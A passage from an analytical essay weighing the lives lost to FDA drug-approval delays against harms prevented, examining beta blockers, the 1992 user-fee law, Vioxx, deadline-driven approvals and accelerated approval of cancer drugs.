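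If we exclude high blood pressure and stroke, a year's delay causes 8,000 to 22,000 deaths a decade, or 3,000 to 12,000 if we also exclude tuberculosis. Those figures are close to the 5,000 to 10,000 casualties that caution prevented. But excluding high blood pressure and stroke entirely goes too far, since some of those patients would certainly have benefited from earlier approval. The FDA may also have contributed to the slow uptake of blood pressure drugs. For many years it approved them only for severe high blood pressure, and companies could not advertise them for moderate cases, where they also help.

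Most of the lives in his table were also saved by drugs that the FDA had approved before 1962, when its delays were short. So he was estimating how many people would die from longer delays if later drugs saved lives as fast as the drugs of the 1950s had, not counting people who died because of the 1962 rules.

The safety figure has a similar weakness, because foreign casualties are only a rough guide to what American rules prevented. Of the drugs behind the three big disasters, the FDA blocked only thalidomide, and Gieringer thinks it may have done so by accident. Wardell and Lasagna concluded that testing before approval could not have detected the danger of the inhalers, which appeared only when patients overused them. Strict rules also don't stop every dangerous drug. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that the FDA approved the blood pressure drug Posicor in 1997, and that the drug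 was a suspected cause of 100 reported deaths before its withdrawal a year later.

Disasters of this size are also too rare to give a reliable rate. If they happen at random, three in 30 years is compatible with a true average of anywhere from less than one to almost nine over the same period. Tripling Gieringer's 5,000 to allow for this uncertainty gives 15,000 casualties a decade, which is still below his lowest estimate of the lives lost to delay. Uncertainty about disasters therefore weakens his conclusion less than doubts about how quickly patients used new drugs do. Delay probably killed more people than caution saved in those decades, but perhaps not many times more.

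### Beta blockers and the claim of 70,000 deaths

The most cited example of deadly delay is beta blockers, drugs that reduce the effect of adrenaline on the heart so that it beats more slowly and needs less oxygen. The FDA approved the first, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain. Results in animals then made it worry that beta blockers might cause cancer. The agency imposed a moratorium on approving them, according to *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that campaigns for looser drug regulation. Econlib reports that the FDA ordered long-term animal studies, and that critics thought the wait unjustified because beta blockers could save at least 10,000 lives a year.

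In November 1981 the FDA approved the beta blocker timolol for preventing second heart attacks. It estimated that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. There are three well-known estimates of what the delay cost:

- The trial that persuaded the FDA had appeared seven months earlier. At the FDA's rate, Gieringer calculates, about 4,000 to 5,800 people died in those months.
- Wardell argued that doctors had evidence for beta blockers as early as 1974. Counting from then gives a delay of seven years and 45,000 to 70,000 deaths.
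- The Competitive Enterprise Institute says that the FDA spoke of up to 17,000 lives a year, and concludes that as many as 100,000 people may have died waiting. The *Wall Street Journal* had published an editorial with the headline "100,000 Killed" in the month of the approval.

The yearly figure depends on how many patients take the drug and how much it helps them. *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Cosentino, Cutore and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of the early trials. Among Norwegian heart attack survivors, 7.7% died suddenly on timolol, compared with 13.9% on a placebo. In another trial, 7.2% of patients died from any cause on propranolol, compared with 9.8% on a placebo.

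To save 10,000 lives a year at timolol's rate, doctors would have to start about 160,000 heart attack survivors on the drug annually. At propranolol's rate they would have to start about 385,000, and saving 17,000 lives would take about 650,000 patients. Doctors were slow to prescribe the drugs even after the FDA approved them, and in 1999 fewer than half of the patients who might have benefited were getting a prescription. If the FDA's estimate assumed that nearly all eligible patients would take timolol, the number of lives lost in each year of delay was much smaller than the estimate.

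#### Was the evidence of 1974 good enough?

Yusuf and colleagues' review of 16 long-term trials, summarised in *Beta Blocker Use After Acute Myocardial Infarction*, suggests why doctors were unsure about beta blockers in the 1970s. Across all the trials, the drugs cut deaths from 10% to about 8%. But very few individual trials showed a significant fall in second heart attacks, and the benefit became clear only when the reviewers combined the results.

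A fall in the death rate from 10% to 8% is hard to detect. With 200 patients in each group, researchers would expect 20 deaths on a placebo and 16 on the drug, and chance alone often produces a difference of four. A trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

In 1974, the FDA had signs of a benefit but much weaker evidence than it did in 1981. Patients died in the years between, and approving the drug early would have been the right decision. But the FDA could not have made an exception for the one drug that later turned out to work. Under a rule loose enough to approve beta blockers on the 1974 evidence, it would also have approved other drugs with equally weak evidence, including some that did nothing. The total of 70,000 deaths measures the benefit of such a rule but leaves out its harms.

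#### Could doctors have used propranolol?

American doctors could already legally prescribe propranolol, a beta blocker, to heart attack survivors, even though the FDA had not approved it for that purpose. By 1981 they had other beta blockers too. Koch-Weser describes atenolol and timolol as the fourth and fifth the FDA approved for high blood pressure, so any moratorium had ended before timolol's approval.

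Gieringer concedes the point about propranolol in a footnote, but replies that doctors are usually reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. He is probably right that FDA approval would have encouraged them. But the propranolol trial later showed that the drug, which Americans had been able to buy since 1968, prevented deaths after heart attacks. Doctors had lacked a convincing trial, and approving timolol in 1974 would not have given them one.

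An essay reposted online reports that Wardell's 1978 estimate of 10,000 lives a year was for the beta blocker practolol. Gieringer includes the same drug in his list of drug disasters, with about 1,000 British injury claims, 100 of them severe. Doctors discovered its side effects only after British patients had taken it for a combined 250,000 years. Beta blockers as a group were worth having, but practolol, which critics wanted sooner, was dangerous.

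#### Do later trials change the estimate?

Hospitals now treat most heart attacks by reopening the blocked artery, which doctors call reperfusion. Medical Xpress' *In reperfusion era, β-blockers have no mortality benefit in MI* (2014) reports on a review of 60 trials with 102,003 patients. In trials done before reperfusion became common, beta blockers cut the death rate by 14%. In later trials the reduction was 2%, which could easily be due to chance.

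Newer evidence is consistent with this. *Beta-blocker therapy after myocardial infarction* (Cataldo-Miranda, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combined seven randomised trials from 2000 onwards and found 11% fewer deaths with beta blockers, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The benefit depends largely on how badly the heart attack has damaged the heart. An analysis of 17,801 patients whose hearts still pumped normally found no benefit, while a smaller one of 1,885 patients with slightly weakened hearts found 25% fewer deaths, heart attacks and cases of heart failure. In *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction* (2026), Jernberg, who helped run one of the trials, argues that doctors should stop routinely giving the drugs to patients whose hearts pump normally.

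These results are of little use for judging the effect on patients in the 1970s, when hospitals seldom reopened arteries. The older trials are more relevant to the FDA's delay, and they suggest that the early results somewhat overstated the benefit. Their 14% reduction is about half the 26% in the propranolol trial, but it includes trials that lasted only a few days or weeks, when the drugs help less. *β Blockade after myocardial infarction* (Freemantle, Cleland and colleagues, 1999) found a 23% reduction in the odds of death in long-term trials. So the benefit was real, and later research only modestly lowers the estimate of lives lost.

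The estimate of 4,000 to 5,800 deaths is much easier to defend than the estimate of 45,000 to 70,000, because it counts only deaths after a convincing trial appeared. But it still assumes that doctors would have given the drug to patients immediately.

#### A weaker example

The Competitive Enterprise Institute also cites interleukin-2, which the FDA took more than three years to approve for advanced kidney cancer. Nine European countries had it by then. The institute assumes that the drug would have helped one in ten of those who died of the disease, and concludes that the delay may have contributed to more than 3,000 deaths. But the trials showed that 15% to 20% of patients had a remission of six months or longer, and the drug killed about 5%. A remission may give a patient only a few more months, so counting each one as a life saved exaggerates the loss, and an estimate in life-years would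 be more informative.

### The evidence for strict trials

Gieringer's figure of 8 to 19 months covers only the FDA's review of trials that companies have already finished, while the best evidence from defenders of strict approval concerns the trials themselves. A person can therefore accept both arguments, and want faster review without wanting weaker proof.

#### The Drug Efficacy Study

The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved earlier without proof that they worked. The agency asked the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, to examine them. This Drug Efficacy Study covered more than 3,000 products and 16,000 claims about what they could treat. By 1984 the FDA had taken final action on most of 3,443 products:

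| FDA's finding | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 2,225 | 65% |
| Not effective | 1,051 | 31% |
| Still pending | 167 | 5% |

Nearly a third of the products that companies had been selling failed the test. This is hard to reconcile with a 2005 claim by Peltzman in *Quotations*, a collection of economists' criticisms of the FDA. He wrote that before 1962 the market weeded out ineffective drugs very quickly, and that their sales fell within a few months. If so, companies should have stopped selling most of these products before the review began.

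The study also covers the new brands and mixtures of old drugs that Peltzman's 1973 article left out.

The count of 1,051 "not effective" products does not show that a third of American prescriptions were useless, because it gives a product that hardly anyone bought the same weight as a best-seller. Some of these products may also have worked, since "not effective" meant that a product lacked adequate evidence. The FDA was still deciding cases 22 years after the law passed, so many ineffective products stayed on sale for years under the strict rule.

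To compare any deaths from these products with deaths from delay, we would need to know what patients would have taken instead. Suppose that 100,000 patients a year take a useless drug, that 10% of them would otherwise have taken one that cuts their risk of dying by two percentage points, and that the useless drug stays on sale for 20 years. It would then cause 4,000 deaths. If no effective treatment exists, the useless drug wastes money but causes no deaths. Nobody has made this calculation for the 1,051 products, so the study is strong evidence of waste but only indirect evidence of lost lives.

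#### Useless drugs with hidden dangers

An efficacy test can also protect patients from dangers that a safety test would miss. Doctors gave the hormone DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. It later caused vaginal cancer in some of their daughters, and Gieringer lists 150 projected deaths and 400 other casualties. The cancers took nearly a generation to appear, so no reasonable safety trial would have found them. But Gieringer notes that DES would have failed the efficacy test introduced in 1962.

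One of the best arguments for the efficacy requirement is that every new drug carries some risk that nobody has discovered yet. Patients may gain from taking that risk if the drug works, but an ineffective drug exposes them to it without any benefit.

#### Promising drugs that fail in late trials

Drugs that enter Phase 3 have already looked encouraging in patients, but only 25% to 30% of them get through it, according to FDA figures. If the agency approved drugs after Phase 2, patients would receive each successful drug one to four years sooner. For each one, they would also receive two or three drugs that would not have passed Phase 3.

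Not all of those others are useless. A trial can miss a real benefit by chance, and a company may stop for business reasons. But even if half of them worked, patients and doctors would have many ineffective drugs to choose from and no good way to identify them.

Beta blockers, for example, looked good in one large trial and disappointed in a larger one. In the 1980s, the ISIS-1 trial tested an injection of atenolol within hours of a heart attack, followed by a week of tablets. Cosentino and colleagues report that among more than 16,000 patients, 3.9% of those on atenolol died of heart or blood vessel disease in the first week, compared with 4.6% of the others, a statistically significant difference.

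A later trial, COMMIT, gave early metoprolol or a placebo to more than 45,000 patients. Metoprolol reduced the odds of another heart attack by 18% and of a dangerous heart rhythm by 17%. But it raised the risk of cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood, by 30%. The drug had no clear effect on the combined number of deaths, heart attacks and cardiac arrests. Doctors have largely stopped giving early injections routinely.

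This example shows that the same kind of drug can help at one time and do harm at another, and that even a trial with 16,000 patients may not settle the question. A regulator who approved every use of beta blockers because one use had worked would have approved this harmful one too. The example does not overturn the case for timolol, which patients took as tablets for much longer after they had stabilised.

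### Bad drugs that companies never submit

Strict rules also prevent harm before an application reaches the FDA. The costs and standards that cause drug loss also discourage companies from developing useless or dangerous drugs, an effect economists call deterrence.

Strict rules may have kept two of the drugs in Gieringer's table, practolol and the concentrated isoproterenol inhaler, out of the United States without the FDA ever rejecting them, since no company submitted either one. He estimates that the inhaler could have killed about 8,000 American children. If its maker didn't apply because it expected the FDA to refuse, strict rules prevented those deaths. If the maker had some other reason, such as poor expected sales, the FDA deserves no credit. Casualty figures can't show which explanation is right, because they would be the same under both.

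We know about the harm these two drugs caused only because companies sold them in other countries. The United States is such a large market that a company may abandon a drug it cannot hope to sell there. A bad drug abandoned for this reason harms nobody, so it cannot appear in a comparison of American and foreign casualties. Gieringer's figure of 5,000 therefore leaves out part of the harm that strict rules prevent, just as his delay figure leaves out good drugs that companies abandoned.

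The drugs missing from the market after the 1962 law included both useful and doubtful ones. Peltzman estimated that about 25 fewer new molecules a year reached the market. If a fifth of these were doubtful, the same share as among molecules introduced just before the law, Americans lost about 20 useful drugs a year and avoided five doubtful ones. If nearly a third were ineffective, as in the Drug Efficacy Study, they lost about 17 useful drugs a year and avoided eight ineffective ones.

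Even these proportions may overstate how good the missing drugs would have been. Companies choose which drugs to develop partly based on what approval requires, and without an efficacy requirement they could put more money into drugs that sell well but do little. On the other hand, some of the missing drugs might have been much better than average, and a single drug that prevents thousands of deaths a year could outweigh many useless ones.

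The harm avoided by deterring bad drugs is as hard to see as the deaths from delay, because patients who never took a bad drug cannot know that it would have hurt them. When a company abandons a drug early, its files usually contain too little data to show whether the drug was good or bad. To find out, someone would have to finish testing it, and companies have little reason to pay for that.

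## What happened when the FDA reviewed drugs faster?

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay the FDA to review their applications and the agency aims to answer by a deadline. Average approval time fell from 28 months to 19 within a few years, while the legal standard of proof stayed the same. Economists have since tried to work out whether patients gained more from getting good drugs sooner than they lost from getting bad ones, and the answer depends largely on the arthritis painkiller Vioxx.

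### The user-fee law

In 1993 a company paid $100,000 to submit an application with clinical data, plus yearly fees for its factories and products. By 2004 the application fee had reached $573,500, and fees covered about half the cost of drug review. The FDA used much of the money to hire reviewers. Its drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

In return, the agency agreed to act on 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within 12 months. In 1997 Congress began cutting the standard limit to 10 months. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out that no law requires the FDA to meet these goals. But the fee programme ends every five years unless Congress renews it, and *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) explains that the FDA risked losing the programme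 if it missed the goals.

Sending the company a list of problems also counts as acting on an application, so the average approval takes longer than the deadlines suggest.

The 1992 law mainly changed how long the FDA took to review the results of trials that companies had already finished, while the 1962 law made several changes at once. This makes the 1992 law the best available test of the effect of delay alone. If reviewers apply the same standard sooner, both good and bad drugs should arrive earlier, but the share of bad ones should stay the same. A rise in that share would suggest that hurried reviewers were making more mistakes.

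It is still an imperfect test:

- Approval times were already falling before 1992, and patient groups, especially people with AIDS, were pressing for faster decisions.
- The law brought in more reviewers as well as deadlines. Extra staff may have improved reviews while time pressure made them worse.
- The standard of proof did not stay entirely fixed. The FDA introduced accelerated approval, which accepts less evidence for some serious diseases, at about the same time. The 1997 act that renewed the fees also let the agency accept one trial with confirmatory evidence.

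### How much sooner drugs arrived

*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) is the most detailed attempt to weigh the law's benefits against its harms. Its analysis begins with approval times for new drugs.

| Period | Average approval time | Median approval time |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–86 | 33.6 months | 27.1 months |
| 1987–92 | 28.2 months | 23.8 months |
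| First user-fee act, 1992–97 | 18.6 months | 16.2 months |
| Second user-fee act, 1997–2002 | 16.1 months | 12.3 months |

To separate the law's effect from the earlier trend, the researchers fitted an equation to data on 662 drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2002, adjusting for the type of disease, the drug's priority status and how long the company had spent on trials. Approval times had been falling by about 1.7% a year before the law. They fell by 9% to 10% a year under the first act and about 5% a year under the second.

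The economists then removed the extra decline to estimate how long each drug's approval would have taken without the law. For drugs submitted in the last year of the first act, their equation implies that approval took a third less time than it otherwise would have. A drug the FDA approved in 12 months would have taken 18. This estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued, so it counts any speed-up that AIDS campaigners would have won anyway as an effect of the law.

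### What earlier access was worth

Philipson and colleagues had American sales figures for 284 drugs from 1998 to 2002, and estimated sales in other years from a typical drug's sales over 15 years on the market. They then moved each drug's whole sales curve later by the extra wait they had estimated, and calculated how much less the later sales would be worth at a 3% discount rate. They calculated that the law had raised the value of sales by about $14 billion, and that companies had gained $11 billion after production costs and user fees.

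The gain to patients is harder to estimate because it depends on how much of a drug's benefit the company captures through its price. In the low case, companies capture all of it until the patent expires, and patients benefit only when cheap generics arrive. In the high case, patients gain half as much as companies while the patent lasts, and after it expires they gain twice as much as in the low case.

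| Effect of faster approval, in 1992 dollars | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to companies | $11 billion | $11 billion |
| Gain to patients | $7 billion | $19 billion |
| Total, after rounding | $18 billion | $31 billion |
| Total in life-years, at $100,000 each | 180,000 | 310,000 |

The economists calculated the 180,000 to 310,000 life-years in the last row by dividing the total gain in dollars by $100,000, and more than a third of that gain was company profits. They did not count any patients who lived longer, though people often quote the figure as if the law had added those years to patients' lives. The patients' gain alone is equivalent to 70,000 to 190,000 life-years. If a life-year is worth $300,000, which the economists also considered, the total including profits falls to between 60,000 and 103,000. Like Peltzman's work on the 1962 law, the calculation relies on sales,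 which are a poor guide to how much a drug improves health.

The published version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), has a slightly wider range of $14 billion to $31 billion, or 140,000 to 310,000 life-years.

### The harm from withdrawn drugs

Nine of the drugs that companies submitted under the first two acts later came off the market for safety reasons. To estimate the most harm that faster review could have done, Philipson and colleagues assumed that the FDA would never have approved any of the nine without the law, and that none of them had helped anyone. They counted the deaths in the FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System, a database of cases in which a doctor, patient or company suspects that a drug caused harm. They assumed that each person who died would otherwise have lived to a normal age.

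The total was 3,252 deaths and about 55,600 lost life-years. Vioxx caused 1,349 of those deaths, Baycol, a cholesterol drug, caused 883, and Rezulin, a diabetes drug, caused 688. A later summary, *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun 2007), put the cost at no more than $5.6 billion if each lost life-year is valued at $100,000, or $16.6 billion if it is valued at $300,000, compared with a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion.

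On these figures the law did more good than harm, but at $300,000 per life-year the low estimate of the gain is barely larger than the loss. The calculation also leaves out about 16,000 patients who survived hospitalization. The economists admit that these cases could cancel the gain if each were costly enough, but at $100,000 per life-year each would have to cost about $770,000 to cancel even the low estimate. The omission therefore matters little if 16,000 is close to the true number.

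More seriously, the database misses most cases. The economists called their figure an "extreme upper bound", which fairly describes their assumptions about the nine drugs but not their count of deaths. Reporting is largely voluntary, and the FDA warns that nobody can use the database to calculate how often a drug causes harm. Reviews of such systems have found that for some kinds of drugs 94% of harmful events go unreported. Vioxx deaths were especially likely to be missing, because heart attacks are too common for doctors to suspect a painkiller.

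### How many people did Vioxx kill?

The best-known estimate of the harm Vioxx caused comes from the FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues, who published it in *The Lancet* in 2005. They used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a health plan in California, to compare heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx and patients taking other painkillers from 1999 to 2001. They applied the difference to the number of Vioxx prescriptions nationwide and estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious cases of heart disease. If 44% of those were fatal, Vioxx killed about 39,000 to 62,000 Americans.

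A 2024 re-analysis repeated the calculation by Philipson and colleagues with these deaths instead of the 1,349 from the FDA's database. It kept their average of 16.2 years lost per death.

| Source of the Vioxx figure | Deaths | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the FDA | 1,349 | 21,815 |
| *Lancet* study, low estimate | 38,720 | 627,264 |
| *Lancet* study, high estimate | 61,600 | 997,920 |

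Changing this one input reverses the result. Even the low estimate for Vioxx is twice the highest estimate of what the law gained. In the re-analysis, the law left Americans between $1 billion and $201 billion worse off. The range is wide because it combines different discount rates and values for a life-year. With a 3% discount rate and $100,000 per life-year, the low estimate of the Vioxx toll is about $49 billion, compared with a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion.

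The *Lancet* figure is uncertain because it extends the experience of one health plan to the whole country. The FDA official Sandra Kweder objected that these were not real deaths but the product of a mathematical model, which is equally true of every estimate of deaths from delay. The reversal holds even if the figure is not very accurate. If the figures for the other eight drugs stay the same, the harm exceeds the gain once Vioxx deaths pass 9,000 in the low case or 17,000 in the high case. So even if the lower *Lancet* estimate is twice the true number, the law still did more harm than good, provided that faster review was responsible for all the deaths.

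### Did faster review cause the Vioxx deaths?

The user-fee law probably caused only a small share of the harm from Vioxx. To make the case against the law as strong as possible, Philipson and colleagues assumed that the FDA would never have approved Vioxx without it. A re-analysis of their work keeps this assumption, although its author concedes that nobody knows whether it is true.

Merck applied for approval of Vioxx in November 1998, and the FDA approved it six months later. According to the equation that Philipson and colleagues fitted, the law had cut approval times for drugs submitted that year by about 23%. Without the law, the review would have taken nearly eight months, and Vioxx would have gone on sale about two months later. If the deaths attributed to Vioxx were spread evenly over the 64 months it was on sale, a two-month delay would have prevented about 3% of them, or 1,100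 to 1,700 deaths. Those deaths represent 18,000 to 28,000 life-years, far less than the estimated gain from the law.

A much longer review might have made more difference. At the average pace of 1987–92, the FDA would have decided in early 2001. By then Merck had published a large trial in which patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on another painkiller, naproxen. The FDA might have refused the drug or approved it with a strong warning. But the FDA did see that trial and still left Vioxx on sale until Merck withdrew it in 2004, so it is hard to be confident that the agency would have refused to approve it.

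Those four years affected the toll more than the two months did. A harmful drug does more damage the longer it stays on sale, so a regulator that approves drugs quickly also needs to detect and withdraw harmful ones quickly.

### Approvals just before the deadline

A deadline could also do harm that this calculation misses. A reviewer with a week left might approve a drug she would otherwise have questioned further. In that case, the law would have changed which drugs reached the market, as well as when.

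The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn looked for this effect in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008). They found that approvals did cluster before deadlines. According to CTV News, the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at other times.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a later paper by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), shows the pattern in more detail, using 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. No such peak appeared before the law. When Congress moved the deadline for standard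 drugs from 12 months to 10, the peak moved too.

The 2008 study compared the safety records of drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those of drugs it approved at other times. The pre-deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label. They included Vioxx, Baycol, Rezulin and the painkiller Bextra.

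Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate for them is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. The data are compatible with a risk only slightly higher than normal or one many times higher.

### The dispute over the data

The FDA challenged the study immediately. Its staff could not reproduce the numbers, and their own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among pre-deadline drugs, but too few for the difference to be statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse. Another official, Douglas Throckmorton, said that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

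That is hard to reconcile with Carpenter's data, in which only 28% of drugs fell into the two-month window. This may be because the two sides measured from different dates. Carpenter's team counted from the date a company first submitted a drug, but a company that answers the FDA's objections and resubmits gets a new deadline.

Carpenter admitted in July 2008 that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said that the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the effect of his corrections on the share of drugs with either a withdrawal or a black-box warning:

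| | Approved just before the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected figures | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The corrections reduced the odds ratio from about 5 to a little over 3. The corrected percentages amount to roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but misclassifying a few drugs could change the result substantially.

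In 2012 Carpenter and colleagues repeated the analysis with 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease each drug treated, its novelty and the company's experience. The odds were 6.9 times as high for withdrawals and 3.3 times as high for black-box warnings. The published standard errors imply ranges of about 1.5 to 32 and 1.2 to 9, so adding about two years of approvals had not made the estimates much more precise.

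Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the 2012 data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between drugs. When they corrected the errors and accounted for those differences, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Clark Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had responded to the 2008 study for the agency, so both sides were defending their earlier positions.

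#### Are pre-deadline drugs simply harder cases?

Even if Carpenter's data are right, the deadline may not have caused the safety problems. Reviewers can approve an obviously good drug early, which leaves the doubtful ones for later. Drugs often miss the deadline because the FDA asks for more information, and the extra data may reveal dangers before approval. Drugs approved just before the deadline are therefore likely to be riskier than those approved early and less thoroughly examined than those approved late.

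Carpenter and colleagues partly answer this objection by comparing drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at the same point in a review before deadlines existed. They report that their results still hold. They also suggest that deadlines could do harm by rushing the end of a review, when reviewers write the drug's label and consult outside experts. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of having to rush these steps, and drugs under the deadline system were significantly less likely to go before an advisory committee. A rushed label could explain later black-box warnings better than it explains withdrawals.

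Their estimate of the harm to patients is much less convincing. They associate each withdrawal with almost 30,000 additional death reports, although they call the figure only suggestive. That is about nine times as many as Philipson and colleagues, who used reports to the same agency, found for all nine withdrawn drugs combined.

Newer research doesn't settle the question, because it seldom separates the effect of faster review from the effect of weaker evidence. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites studies that link faster approval to more safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* notes that the FDA takes safety action more often on drugs from its expedited programmes. But those programmes often accept shorter trials or surrogate endpoints, so weaker evidence could be responsible rather than faster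 review.

### Speed with the same standard of proof

Philipson and colleagues found that the overall share of drugs withdrawn stayed at about 2% to 3% after the FDA began working to deadlines, and that drugs came off the market about as quickly as before. This suggests that deadlines didn't make the FDA much more careless, but withdrawals are too rare for the evidence to be conclusive. With 300 drugs in each period, a statistical test would usually miss even a doubling from 2.5% to 5%. Extra reviewers may also have prevented some mistakes while deadlines caused others.

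Faster review under the same standard was probably worth it, because useful drugs arrived several months sooner. The case against the law depends on blaming it for at least 9,000 deaths from Vioxx, but the law probably caused fewer than 2,000. If deadlines do cause rushed decisions, the FDA could reduce the harm by allowing extra time for doubtful drugs without slowing the rest.

The gain was also small compared with the value of the drugs themselves. In the high case, the 284 drugs were worth about $2.5 trillion over their time on the market, and earlier approval added only 1.2%. An average drug was worth nearly $9 billion, so losing four of them would have cancelled the benefit of getting the others sooner. The amount of evidence the FDA requires affects whether companies develop a drug at all, so it could matter far more than how quickly the FDA reviews that evidence.

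## What happened when the FDA accepted less evidence?

The FDA has lowered its evidence requirements in two main ways since 1992. For serious diseases, it can approve a drug that improves a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, and wait for proof that patients live longer or feel better. It has also approved a growing number of drugs after one successful trial instead of two. Both changes can bring drugs to patients sooner, but they also let through more drugs that don't work.

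### How accelerated approval works

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 to get HIV drugs to patients sooner. Cancer drugs now receive 85% of these approvals, according to Fortune (2024). To qualify, a drug must treat a serious condition that existing drugs do not treat well, and it must improve a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds, but if it fails, the company or the FDA should take the drug off the market for that use.

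Cancer trials often use one of two surrogates. The response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Progression-free survival is how long patients live before their cancer gets worse. Researchers can measure shrinkage within months, often without a comparison group, because tumours seldom shrink on their own. Showing that a drug lengthens life usually takes a comparison group and several years.

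A drug can improve the surrogate without helping the patient. A tumour may shrink but soon grow back, or the drug's side effects may cancel out the benefit of shrinking it.

### The heart-rhythm drugs

The best-known warning about surrogates comes from heart disease. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, flecainide and encainide, suppressed these beats well. The FDA approved them in 1985 and 1986 for patients with dangerous rhythms. Doctors also gave them to people with milder ones, expecting to prevent deaths.

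The US government paid for the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether the drugs prevented deaths. The researchers first gave each patient a drug and kept only those whose irregular beats it suppressed, so the drugs had already improved the surrogate in everyone who remained. They then randomly assigned these patients to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo.

Echt and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo (3.5%). That is about 4,800 extra deaths per 100,000 patients treated. The drugs suppressed the mild irregular beats but sometimes triggered fatal ones.

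CAST shows that a surrogate can mislead even when the biology seems clear. It also shows the value of a confirmatory trial, because doctors would have struggled to notice the harm without one. Heart attack survivors often die suddenly, so a doctor whose patient died on flecainide would normally have blamed the heart disease.

### How many cancer drugs proved to work

In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (*JAMA*, 2024), Ian Liu and his colleagues checked whether cancer drugs with accelerated approval had been proven to lengthen life or improve its quality. Of the 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, all with at least five years of follow-up, only 43% had shown such a benefit in a confirmatory trial, yet the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024). Companies had withdrawn 22%, and the other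 15% were still unresolved (Becker's Hospital Review).

About 20 of the 46 had shown a benefit, and the FDA had converted about 29 to regular approval, so it must have converted at least nine without proof that patients lived longer or better. Across all 129 approvals from 2013 to 2023, it converted seven based on tumour shrinkage alone, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*.

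These figures probably understate how many of the drugs help patients. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* objects that imatinib, sold as Gleevec, would fail the same test. The FDA gave imatinib accelerated approval for a form of leukaemia in 2001, based on patients' blood counts. Nobody has run a randomised trial designed to show that it lengthens life, but the number of Americans dying of that leukaemia fell sharply as doctors adopted the drug. Two of the unproven conversions that Liu's team highlighted were for drugs that treat the same disease.

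The objection is sound, but few drugs have an effect large enough to appear in national death statistics. Only a controlled trial can show whether a drug adds two months of life.

### What early access was worth

In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated how much time accelerated approval added to patients' lives. They studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way from 2012 to 2020, counting a drug more than once if it treated several cancers. For each use, they estimated how many patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, received the drug before its regular approval or withdrawal. They then applied the survival difference from the drug's trials to those patients.

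| Result for survival | Cancer uses | Medicare patients | Extra Medicare spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug lengthened life | 27 | 80,885 | $6.7 billion |
| Trials found no longer survival | 30 | 86,085 | $11.9 billion |
| Unknown | 33 | 11,738 | $1.4 billion |

Early access added about 76,000 life-years, or an average of five months per patient. Three approved uses accounted for 68% of the total: nivolumab for melanoma, pembrolizumab for lung cancer, and pemetrexed in a combination for lung cancer. The other 87 uses added about 24,000 life-years. Of these, 41 added no life-years and four reduced them.

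The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per life-year gained, ranging from $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. The life-years gained were worth $7.6 billion if valued at $100,000 each, well below the cost, and $22.8 billion if valued at $300,000 each, slightly above the cost.

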